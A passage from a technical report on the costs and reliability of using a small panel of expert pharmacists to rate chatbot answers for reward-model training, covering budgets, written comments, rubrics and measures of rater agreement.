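| Mercor's second listing | 90–150 | $225,000–$375,000 |
| Medians for medicine and nursing, late 2026 | 37–180 | $93,000–$450,000 |

The salary excludes pensions, insurance and the cost of covering the pharmacists' shifts, so the hospital would save less than it seems. Mercor's rates are high for pharmacists. According to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 29-1051.00*, only a tenth of US pharmacists earned $82.71 an hour or more in 2024.

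The next table uses $100 an hour, which lies within both of Mercor's ranges. The times for training and checking are assumptions too.

| Item | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 30,000 at five minutes each | 2,500 | $250,000 |
| Training and practice | Ten hours per pharmacist | 200 | $20,000 |
| Second look | 5% of the ratings, five minutes each | 125 | $12,500 |
| Total | | 2,825 | $282,500 |

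Each rating costs about $8 and each answer $25, before training and checks. The total excludes the computers, the engineers who build the form, and any fee a recruiter adds to the pharmacists' pay.

The schedule may be a bigger problem than the price. Meta's reward model became much less accurate on later batches of comparisons, and a pharmacists' chatbot would also change over 25 weeks. The developers could divide the work into weekly batches of 400 answers, each taken from the latest version of the chatbot. They could also hire people for longer hours, such as the 15 to 30 or more a week in Mercor's second listing. Twenty pharmacists on those hours would finish the ratings in four to eight weeks, but few people with a full-time job on a hospital ward could work that much.

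### The price of a comment

Direct measurements of the time a comment adds to a rating are hard to find. In OpenAI's WebGPT project, each comparison took ten minutes, but that included scores and marks as well as the verdict, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for free text. The length of the comments gives a rough lower limit on the time spent writing them.

Nvidia asked its annotators to justify their choice between two answers in 10 to 50 words and to comment on each answer in 50 to 250 words. The comments averaged 438 characters, or about 75 words, so most annotators evidently stayed near the minimum. At an assumed typing speed of 40 words a minute, a justification takes 15 to 75 seconds and an average comment just under two minutes. The pharmacist's 15-word remark about the adult dose would take her about 20 seconds to type. Thinking about what to write takes longer, but she has already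 done part of that work to choose a score.

If a short comment adds one minute, comments on all 30,000 ratings take 500 hours and cost $50,000. In the same 500 hours, the pharmacists could produce 6,000 more ratings, a 20% increase. In the WebGPT project, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. If the pharmacists' ratings followed the same curve, 20% more of them would add about half a point. If each comment took two minutes, the alternative would be 40% more ratings, which would add about 0.9 points.

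Written comments would need to improve the reward model only slightly to be a better use of time than extra ratings. When Alibaba's researchers rewarded a reward model for giving the same reasons as people, its average score rose by about two points. But they measured this on other benchmarks and used comments from Nvidia's annotators, so the result only suggests that a minute of writing could be worth the time. The comparison also assumes that extra ratings would help the pharmacists as little as they helped WebGPT, which started with many more comparisons than a new panel would have.

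The pharmacists could avoid most of the writing by commenting only on faulty answers. If 16% of the answers were wrong, as in the earlier example about painkillers and blood thinners, they would write 4,800 comments, which would take 80 hours and cost $8,000. But a reward for sound reasons would then need something like the auxiliary model of Wang, Wang and colleagues to cover the answers without comments.

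### What other projects bought

Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on the data and human evaluations for ILF, the method that trains a chatbot on rewritten answers. They hired experienced annotators through the company Surge AI. For each Reddit post, one person compared two summaries, commented on a third and wrote an ideal summary. The dataset included 5,000 posts for training and 1,398 for development and testing.

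| | ILF | HelpSteer3-Preference | The pharmacists' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,000, plus 1,398 for development and testing | 40,476 pairs | 10,000 answers |
| People per example | 1 | 3 to 5 | 3 |
| Raters in total | Hired through Surge AI | More than 6,400 | 20 |
| Written by each rater | A comment and an ideal summary | A justification of 10 to 50 words, beside longer comments | A comment, if the budget allows |
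| Cost | $40,000 with evaluations | Pay varied with skill and region | About $282,500 |

Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on 5,000 training posts, or $8 per post, which is about the price of one pharmacist's rating. That paid for a comparison, a comment and a summary for each post, as well as their evaluations. Reddit posts are short, and judging a summary of one takes no medical knowledge. The pharmacists' plan also pays three people for every answer, which alone triples the cost.

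HelpSteer3-Preference used far more people. Its annotators made three to five judgements on each of the 40,476 pairs, for a total of 121,000 to 202,000, or about 19 to 32 each. At ten minutes per comparison, the pace of WebGPT's raters, the work would have taken 20,000 to 34,000 hours. The 20 pharmacists, at five hours a week, would need four to six and a half years, so a panel of this size can't copy the large projects. The panel also depends much more on each member, since one pharmacist's odd habit would affect 1,500 ratings, compared with about 30 for a HelpSteer3-Preference annotator.

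Commercial developers spend even more. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as small. Buyers usually discard more of the early batches, while annotators and developers are still agreeing on what counts as a good judgement, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If the pharmacists' developers had to throw away the first five of their 25 weeks, they would lose $50,000 of ratings. A trial with a few hundred answers before the main project would reduce that risk. It would also show whether the training software can read the records. Lambert says a team must have that software in place before collection starts, because data that don't fit the existing system become outdated while engineers adapt it.

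### Computing

A generative reward model takes far more computing to run than a scalar one. A scalar model uses about as much computing to score an answer as a chatbot uses to produce one token (a word or part of a word), whereas a generative model writes a critique that may be hundreds of tokens long. Wang and colleagues put the difference at more than 100 times for models of similar size.

In the team's tests, the extra computing that generative models need produced only a small gain. On RM-Bench, the best generative model scored 84.2% and the best scalar model 82.4%. On JudgeBench, where a different model of each kind did best, the top scores were 75.1% and 73.7%. The two kinds started from different language models, so even this gap may not come from the critiques. Averaging 32 judgements for each answer raised the generative scores to 85.5% and 78.6%, but multiplied the computing needed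 by another 32. The team therefore considers generative models much less practical for training a chatbot, which needs a new score for every answer it tries, and recommends them for small evaluations.

Checking the critiques against human comments makes a generative model take longer to train. Wang, Wang and colleagues timed one training step with and without the check.

| | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
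|---|---|---|
| Reward for the verdict alone | 156 s | 655 s |
| With comments, tasks overlapping | 196 s (26% more) | 766 s (17% more) |
| With comments, one task after another | 289 s (85% more) | 874 s (33% more) |

In each step, the reward model writes a batch of critiques, which takes 95 seconds for the smaller model and 376 for the larger. An outside language model then takes 113 seconds to compare them with the human comments. If this comparison starts as soon as the first critiques are ready, most of it is done by the time the reward model finishes the last one. The rest of the extra time goes to the auxiliary model. The percentage is lower for the larger model partly because the comparison takes the same time for both models.

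This overhead hardly matters for the pharmacists. If they train the smaller model for 1,000 steps on computers that cost $100 an hour, the check adds 11 hours, or $1,100, compared with $50,000 for writing the comments.

### Which costs fall

Better language models reduce the cost of processing comments after the pharmacist has written them. They can sort comments, match them to the right turn, draft rewrites and look for personal details, and cheap models already do some of this work well. To compare critiques with human comments, Wang, Wang and colleagues used a model priced at $2 per million tokens, which agreed with their own labels on 86% of a small test set. A model priced at $15 agreed on 92%. Lambert expects AI feedback to take over more of the process and notes that many new teams already use no human data.

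Expert time is still expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report from October, describes adverts offering civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour and specialists in condensed matter physics $170. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's average rate was $86 an hour and that the company had hired 30,000 contractors the year before. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that customers' annual spending through Mercor rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion in October 2026.

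More hours, higher pay or both could explain the growth in spending, so these figures don't prove that pharmacists' hourly pay is rising. They do make it unlikely that developers with the strongest models have stopped needing experts. Experts may be shifting towards better-paid work writing standards for models to apply. Mercor's *Pharmacologist* listing offers $120 to $170 an hour for work that includes writing about drug interactions and designing test questions with model answers.

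Each useful correction can become more expensive as a chatbot improves. If one answer in ten is wrong, a pharmacist who spends five minutes on each randomly chosen answer finds an error about every 50 minutes, at a cost of $83. If one in 100 is wrong, finding an error takes her more than eight hours and costs $833. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to spot than an adult dose for a six-year-old, so five minutes per answer may no longer be enough.

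## How much a small expert panel can teach

The case for a small panel assumes that pharmacists judge answers about medicines more accurately than parents do, that a reward model learns more from a few accurate labels than from many poor ones, and that what a few experts value also suits the chatbot's other users. Parents' failure to notice errors stated confidently supports the first claim, but the other two need separate tests.

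### A few accurate labels or many poor ones

Suppose a pharmacist is right 90% of the time about whether an answer is safe, and a parent is right 70% of the time. If the parents' mistakes are independent, a majority vote of nine parents is also right about 90% of the time. Enough cheap labels from parents could then replace the expert panel.

More labels can make up for random errors, but not for an error that most raters share. If only 40% of parents would notice that 4 g is an adult limit, the majority of nine parents is right just 27% of the time, and the majority of a larger group is right even less often.

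*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the winner and loser in some of a reward model's training pairs to measure how much random errors harm the model. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so paying experts just to avoid occasional slips would gain little. Accuracy doesn't reflect all of the damage, though. As the researchers swapped more labels, the better answer's average lead in score shrank, which would weaken training because the policy responds to the size of that lead. The correlation between an answer's score and its length also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped.

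*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved substantially on every benchmark when their training pairs came from a careful process with clear guidelines and checks. But the annotators were not experts in every subject they judged, so this is better evidence that careful work helps than that expertise does.

### Whether a few people's standards suit others

About 40 contractors supplied the feedback for InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI split its raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted 69.6% of the preferences of raters outside its training data, compared with 72.4% for raters in it. The small gap suggests that the raters largely shared the same standards, but all of them had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions.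 A second group, hired without the screening test, preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as strongly as the original raters did.

Experts' standards may carry over less well to ordinary users. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions that users had already compared. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, so any two agreed about 70% of the time on average. The physicians matched the users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time. This is a reason not to let the panel alone decide what parents find clear, though it doesn't count against the panel's judgement of a dose.

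The number of raters also matters. As described earlier, Peng and colleagues found that, with the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. A formula from survey statistics may explain why. Suppose each person contributes m questions, and the correlation between questions from the same person is c. Then n questions estimate an average only as precisely as n/(1 + (m − 1)c) independent ones would. If c is 0.05, 10,000 questions from 20 pharmacists are worth about 385 independent questions, and 10,000 from 200 people are worth about 2,900.

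But Peng and colleagues' users probably differed in both what they asked and what they liked, and the experiment did not separate the two. This matters for the panel because 20 pharmacists can rate answers to questions from thousands of parents, which would add variety in the questions but not in the standards used to judge the answers.

A method can also depend on who writes the comments. In an early version of ILF, the researchers wrote the comments themselves. They converted each comment and each rewritten summary into a list of numbers and picked the rewrite whose numbers were closest to the comment's. This worked well because a comment often described the ideal summary. When Scheurer and colleagues tried it on comments from many hired annotators, the chosen rewrite beat a random one only 48.3% of the time, no better than chance. They attribute this to the greater variety of the comments,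 but they did not test that explanation by changing only the number of writers. A method that works for three pharmacists who always write out the correct dose could fail when a fourth writes only "wrong for a child".

### Gaps in what the panel covers

The reward model gets no expert feedback on questions that nobody on the panel asks. Hospital pharmacists playing the role of parents may ask about carbamazepine but not about the herbal tea a grandmother recommended. Drawing questions at random from real parents' chats would help with common subjects but not rare ones. If a subject comes up once in 10,000 questions, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing it.

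A panel of 20 may have only one specialist in a subject. If the children's pharmacist is the only one who rates the answers about children and her scores are low, developers can't tell whether the answers are poor or she is a strict rater, and more ratings from her won't help. The same problem arises when two pharmacists rate different versions of the chatbot.

A colleague could rate some of the same answers, but if he knows less about children, he may miss a fault and seem lenient. Developers therefore need at least two specialists in every high-risk subject. A panel of 20 pharmacists with one specialty each can cover ten subjects this way.

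The panel's judgment may also change during the project. Under the plan costed earlier, each pharmacist gives 1,500 ratings over 25 weeks. She may skim when tired, or get so used to the chatbot's style that she stops noticing vague warnings. If her ratings rise, developers can't tell whether the chatbot has improved or her standards have slipped.

Developers can check whether the pharmacists' ratings drift over time by mixing old answers into new batches. Suppose each pharmacist rates three old answers again every week, and the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of one point. The average change across the panel would then have a standard error of about 0.18 points, so a drift of half a point should be noticeable. Repeating answers doesn't help when pharmacists leave the panel. If the only pregnancy specialist drops out in week 10, the reward model gets no expert feedback on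 how later versions of the chatbot answer questions about pregnancy.

### Reward models that learn individual habits

When a few people supply all the data, a model can learn their habits instead of the task. Geva, Goldberg and Berant studied this in three datasets written by crowd workers (*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, 2019). Giving a model the identity of each example's writer raised its accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. On OpenBookQA, a dataset of science questions, accuracy fell by up to 23 points when the test questions came from people who had written none of the training questions.

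In two of the datasets, including OpenBookQA, moving a small share of an unfamiliar writer's examples into the training set raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points, so these writers' questions were not simply harder. The same change made little difference in the third dataset, which had 380 writers and more than 400,000 examples.

The crowd workers wrote the examples, which left more clues to who they were than scores alone would. Pharmacists who play parents also leave such clues, because they write the questions. If Pharmacist 12 always begins with "Hi, quick question" and dislikes bullet points, the reward model could learn to mark down bullet points after that greeting. It would predict her other ratings well, but would also apply her taste to any parent who opened a chat the same way.

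Comments make raters even easier to tell apart. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that models can learn how each of four regular annotators labels examples and explains those labels. Raters may also share habits. In *Cascading Biases* (2022), models trained on data from annotators who took the same shortcuts usually did worse on other people's examples than models trained on the same amount of data from randomly chosen annotators.

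An ordinary test on a random tenth of the ratings would miss this problem, because the reward model has already trained on other ratings by the same pharmacists, and learning their habits improves its score. Developers have to hold out whole raters instead. They could divide the 20 pharmacists into five groups of four, train on 16 people, test on the other four, and repeat this for each group. If the model predicts new ratings from the 16 much better than ratings from the four, it has probably learned personal habits.

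The training and test answers must not overlap either, or the model may have seen a test answer with another pharmacist's rating. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) notes that removing overlap in both raters and answers can discard much of the data. In the pharmacists' plan, three randomly chosen pharmacists rate each of 10,000 answers. Holding out four pharmacists leaves 24,000 training ratings, but only about 14,700 of them are for answers that none of the four rated.

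Developers can avoid this loss by assigning each group of four its own 2,000 answers in advance. Holding out a group then also holds out its answers, and all 24,000 ratings from the other groups remain usable. Each group's answers would need to cover the same subjects. The groups would also need to rate a small set of shared answers, kept out of this test, so that developers could compare how strict the groups are.

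### How many people should rate each answer

Inter-rater reliability can be expressed as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers. Let V be the variance in the answers' quality and N the variance of one rater's errors. The reliability of a single rater is ρ = V/(V + N), so if N is four times V, ρ is 0.2. Averaging k ratings with independent errors divides N by k, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

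kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, three raters reach (3 × 0.2)/(1 + 2 × 0.2), or 0.43.

| Reliability of one rater | Reliability of three raters | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 3 |

Sixteen raters would be most of the panel, and if they rated every answer, the planned 30,000 ratings would cover only 1,875 answers instead of 10,000. Only the test answers need that many raters, because noisy test ratings can make a good reward model look poor. During training, random errors partly cancel as the reward model learns from many similar answers. The developers could have 16 pharmacists rate each of 200 test answers, which takes 3,200 ratings, and use the other 26,800 to cover a wide variety of training answers.

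The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Suppose half of the variance the pharmacists agree on comes from a shared mistake, such as an outdated dose in their hospital's guideline. The formula still gives 0.8 for 16 raters, but only 0.4 of the variance in their average reflects the quality of the answers. Adding colleagues from the same hospital would increase agreement without correcting the mistake, but a pharmacist from another hospital might notice it.

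Working conditions could have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain may change what raters reward, and that raters who work under the same conditions may change in the same direction. If long shifts lead all the pharmacists to prefer short answers, averaging their ratings won't remove that preference. The effect of strain on ratings is a hypothesis, and most public evidence of strain concerns people who label harmful content, not people who compare answers.

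*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes answer an annotation question without having a preference. A pharmacist who has to choose between two equally safe answers may pick one arbitrarily, and collecting more such votes would not reveal which answer is better.

### Sending the panel contested cases

Developers can use the panel's time better by having language models judge the answers first and sending the pharmacists those on which the models disagree. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this idea in a project that labelled what tutors did in mathematics lessons. Six models applied an early set of written instructions, with 30 possible labels, to 6,595 remarks by tutors. The researchers measured disagreement as

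D = −Σ p · log₂ p / log₂ n

where n is the number of models, p is the share of them that chose a label, and the sum runs over the labels chosen. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. For the paracetamol answer, if three models said "correct", two said "wrong dose" and one said "missing warning", D would be 0.56.

Two education experts each labelled 60 contested remarks and explained their choices. A language model then used the labels and explanations to revise the instructions. The table compares this with other ways of using the experts' time. Accuracy is how often the six models' combined labels matched the experts' on 4,032 other remarks. The table gives the best version where the researchers tried several.

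| What the experts did | Hours per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the early instructions | – | 53.4% |
| Edited a model's proposed revisions | 0.9 | 53.7% |
| Answered a model's questions about the labels | 3.0 | 60.5% |
| Labelled contested remarks and explained why | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Refined the instructions over six months | About 300 | 57.8% |

The 120 explained labels helped the models more than six months of revision had. But the experts wrote their explanations after those six months, so they could draw on what they had learned. He and colleagues also didn't have experts label randomly chosen remarks for comparison, so the gain may come more from the explanations than from the choice of cases. The study covers one project with two experts, and it improved labelling instructions rather than a reward model.

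Choosing cases by uncertainty does not always help. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested chosen and randomly selected comparisons on simulated control tasks. With real labels from crowd workers, none of the methods did better with chosen comparisons than with random ones. The researchers suspect that the crowd's labels mixed several standards. If pharmacists disagree about an answer for good reasons, the reward model may remain uncertain however often developers ask them.

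A reward model's own scores can also identify doubtful cases. Peng and colleagues found that WildReward scored one answer at least 0.2 points above the other in about half of the pairs, and its accuracy on those pairs was 87%. Its accuracy on all the pairs was between 77% and 78%, depending on the size of the model, so it must have been just under 70% on the rest. If the pharmacists reviewed only the close pairs, they would find more than twice as many errors as in the same number of other pairs, but they would miss the 13% of confident choices that were wrong.

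Disagreement between models has the same weakness. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were faithful to news articles. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89% of the time, but each matched the human label only 70% to 74% of the time. If the human labels were right, both models were wrong in at least a fifth of the cases, and looking for disagreement between them would not have revealed those errors. If all six models overlooked the child's age in the paracetamol question, D would be 0 and the pharmacists would never see the answer. The panel therefore needs some random cases too, perhaps 100 of its 400 answers each week. Developers can use the weights described earlier to correct for the larger share of contested answers.

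### Turning comments into scoring rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that a language model can check one by one. Unlike a rating, which applies to one answer, a rubric can score every later answer to the same question. The best-known medical examples come from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric from physicians. Each criterion carries positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

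Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. In one version, a language model marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and the reward is

r = Σ w · c / Σ w

where w is the criterion's weight. The table applies their weights to a rubric that developers might draw up from the pharmacist's comment. The "blunt answer" gives the right dose but no warning or advice.

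| Criterion | Weight | 4 g answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the limit for a six-year-old (essential) | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Avoids giving a child an adult dose (pitfall) | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Explains the interaction with carbamazepine (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Advises checking with a doctor or pharmacist (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
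| Reward | | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The blunt answer correctly gets the higher reward, but this depends on which criteria the rubric includes. If the rubric had ten more optional criteria about style, the 4 g answer's reward would rise to 0.71 if it met them all, while the blunt answer would get 0.33 if it met none. The developers could prevent this by giving a dangerous dose a large negative score or by rejecting any answer that contains one. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall by showing a language model the whole rubric and asking for a single score, which avoids fixed weights but makes the reward harder to inspect.

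To find out whether experts have to write the rubrics, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. The rubric-writing model still had some expert guidance from the reference answers.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from a model's score, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Reward from a model's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
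| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

A model wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' when it had a good answer to work from, and less useful ones when it did not. *Compute as Teacher* (2025), however, reports that rubrics based on a model's own combined answers worked about as well as physicians' rubrics for two of the three models tested. Either way, the pharmacists may not need to write whole rubrics. A comment such as "for a six-year-old it is 1 g in 24 hours" supplies the fact a model is most likely to get wrong, and the model can write the routine criteria.

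In the study by Lyu and colleagues, physicians chose the better answer in each of the 7,034 pairs, and GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric explaining each choice. One physician suggested changes to the rubric, and another had to approve them. The researchers then worked with physicians to condense the recurring points into 119 principles, each for a type of situation, such as an emergency or a question about medicines and their interactions. GPT-5.1 could turn the relevant principles into a rubric for a question that no physician had seen. The table shows what each step added for a model with 4 billion parameters. HealthBench Hard contains the benchmark's most difficult questions.

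| Source of the rubrics | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2% | 46.9% |
| Drafts after physicians' changes | 22.9% | 51.0% |
| Principles, same questions | 24.4% | 51.1% |
| Principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% |

Most of the gain came from the drafts, although these already reflected the physicians' choices. The physicians' changes added 1.7 points on the hard questions and 4.1 on the full benchmark. The principles did at least as well on the same questions and could also cover new ones, which is the most encouraging result for a small panel. A principle such as "match the limit to the patient's age" applies to subjects that no pharmacist has rated. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria worked poorly, but Lyu and colleagues' principles depend on the situation, and GPT-5.1 makes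 them specific to the question.

The physicians spent 632 hours on this work, about a quarter of the time in the pharmacists' plan. But there were 111 of them from many specialties, so the study doesn't show that 20 people could produce equally broad principles. If those 632 hours include the three initial choices on each pair, the physicians spent 5.4 minutes on each question. That is about a minute per person for each choice or review, which leaves little time to look up a dose.

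Training on more distinct questions improved results even when the total amount of training stayed the same. The score on HealthBench Hard rose steadily as the number of questions grew from 1,000 to 20,000, with the largest gains before 5,000.

HealthBench scores may overstate the benefit of rubrics, because the test is itself a set of rubrics. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 both to supply the reward for one training method and to grade the final test, so a policy could score well by learning GPT-4.1's grading tendencies. Lyu and colleagues reduced this risk by training with a different judge, and their model also improved on questions outside medicine. A stronger test of the pharmacists' chatbot would be to have pharmacists who had not helped write the rubrics read its answers.

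### Starting from a general reward model

Developers can start with a reward model that has already learned from many people's preferences about clarity, tone and helpfulness, then continue training it on the pharmacists' ratings, so the panel doesn't have to teach it everything. Ye and colleagues' results give some support for this, because their best reward model without critiques was built on a model already trained on many human preferences. The models they compared also differed in other ways, so this earlier training may explain only part of its lead.

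A simplified formula shows how a few ratings could correct a general model. Suppose it overrates answers that give a child an adult dose by d points, and the panel has rated n answers with this fault. A cautious correction would subtract

d · n / (n + λ)

from the score of every such answer, where the constant λ sets how much evidence the developers want before they trust the panel over the general model. With d = 2 and λ = 10, five ratings lower the score by 0.67 points and 40 ratings lower it by 1.6. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and *PEBS* (2026) uses it to adjust for differences in how raters use the scale. A neural network does not correct one fault at a time like this, but a short period of further training has a similar effect. If the panel has never rated a certain fault, n is zero and the general model's error remains.

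A general model may also be a poor judge of a specialist task. In Gehrmann's test on summaries, the best general language model's judgements had a correlation of 0.50 with people's, while an older model trained on ratings for that task reached 0.59. This supports continuing to train on the pharmacists' ratings instead of relying on a general model alone. But the specialised model's dataset has more than 100,000 human judgements, over three times the 30,000 the panel plans to give, so the result does not show that the panel's ratings would be enough.

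## When the experts disagree

Suppose one pharmacist on the panel rates an answer 5 and another rates it 2. Developers could average the ratings and train on 3.5, but whether that makes sense depends on why the pharmacists disagree.

Two pharmacists may disagree about an answer because one made a slip, such as overlooking that the patient is six and approving the adult dose limit. The rating guideline may also be unclear. If it asks for "complete" answers, one pharmacist may expect a warning about cold remedies that contain paracetamol, while the other expects only an answer to the question. The question may leave out context. If a parent writes "my daughter" without giving her age, one pharmacist may imagine a small child and the other a university student. Finally, the pharmacists may disagree on principle. One may think the chatbot should tell parents a child's dose, while the other thinks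 software should never give a dose for a child it can't weigh.

Experts can correct a slip by looking again, fix a guideline by defining its terms better, and fill in missing context when the age is stated. But the pharmacists who disagree about giving doses haven't made a mistake that a colleague could point out.

### Measuring agreement

People sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two pharmacists judge the same 100 answers, and each calls 90 of them safe. If their judgements were unrelated, they would still both say "safe" about 81 times and "unsafe" once, so they would agree on 82 answers. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far they exceed that level:

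κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two experts agree on 90 of 100 answers, and they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. They agree on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them called unsafe.

Physicians show a similar gap between raw agreement and κ. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of judgements about whether an answer was correct, but the average κ was 0.61. That is the lowest value that counts as "substantial" on the common scale reproduced in *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026).

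*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that measures like κ can mislead when most items get the same label, and prefers Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two pharmacists, AC1 would be 0.88. But the pharmacists' job is to catch rare dangerous answers, and the low κ better reflects that they often disagree about those.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the reliability described in the previous section. One common version counts differences in leniency between raters as error. In the earlier example, Pharmacist 4 gave three answers 3, 4 and 5, and Pharmacist 12 gave them 1, 2 and 3. Their ICC under this version is 0.33, although they rank the answers identically. The ICC also falls when the answers hardly differ in quality, because small differences between raters then make up most of the variation.

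### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how well psychiatrists agree about chatbots. They wrote 90 messages from imagined users, covering ten risks such as supporting suicidal thoughts or going along with delusions. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, for a total of 360 answers.

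Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide and discussing their differences. Each then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the ICC for a single rater and the average rating from each psychiatrist. The last column gives the number of raters needed for their average to reach a reliability of 0.8, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula from the previous section.

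| Quality | ICC | A | B | C | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 42 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 18 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 16 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 16 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 12 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 11 |
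| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 10 |

The researchers use a standard that classes any ICC below 0.40 as poor. They report the worst agreement on suicide and self-harm. Ratings differed from the three psychiatrists' average by 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for those about self-harm, and 0.46 for those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). But the difference was as large for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations as for those about suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably not due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

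In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three different outlooks. Psychiatrist A considered first whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally approved it if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B considered whether the person would go on to seek help, and so counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. Psychiatrist C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't observe.

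The widest gap was over boundaries, where C's average was 1.69 points below A's. C gave a high rating only if the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy.

### Whether more raters would help

The 10 to 42 raters in the table would be enough only if their errors were independent. Jafari and colleagues think that the raters disagree because of different clinical outlooks rather than error, and that a larger panel would therefore not solve the problem.

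Suppose half of all psychiatrists share A's standard and rate an answer 4, while the other half share C's and rate it 2. The average of 42 ratings will be close to 3, although no psychiatrist would give the answer a 3. Another 42 psychiatrists would produce almost the same average, so it is reliable, but it reflects the mix of standards in the profession.

The researchers also doubt that discussion would help. One psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view, and longer training might only teach the group to conform. B also noted that there is no outside result, such as a blood test, to show whether a response is good.

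Parts of this case are weaker than they look. If the same people rate every answer, a constant gap between them does no harm in reinforcement learning, because it changes every reward by the same amount. Differences in how they rank answers do cause harm, but the ICCs in the table don't separate these from constant gaps. Jafari and colleagues point out that 96% of the answers that A rated 4 for boundaries received a 2 from C. But C gave 92% of all answers a 2, so this is weak evidence about how the two would rank them.

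The scoring guide may have caused some of the dispute. For boundaries, it gives a 2 to an answer that has no disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment plans. To earn a 4, an answer must clearly state the chatbot's role and advise seeing a professional when needed. An answer that gives this advice but has no disclaimer and makes no diagnosis fits neither description. Separate questions about the disclaimer and the advice would have shown whether A and C noticed the same things and only weighed them differently.

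C's outlook also looks less coherent in the ratings than in the interview. C gave the highest scores for harm, and in the researchers' scoring guide a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the answers safer than the other experts did. The researchers, however, interpret these scores as a sign that C thought the answers more dangerous.

Jafari and colleagues call the study an existence proof and say that others must replicate it before anyone generalises from it. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study can't separate the influence of the outlook from that of the person. All three trained in the United States, and they judged single answers to invented messages. They rated each answer only once, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed with themselves. They also explained their standards after rating, so hindsight may have made those standards seem tidier than they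 were.

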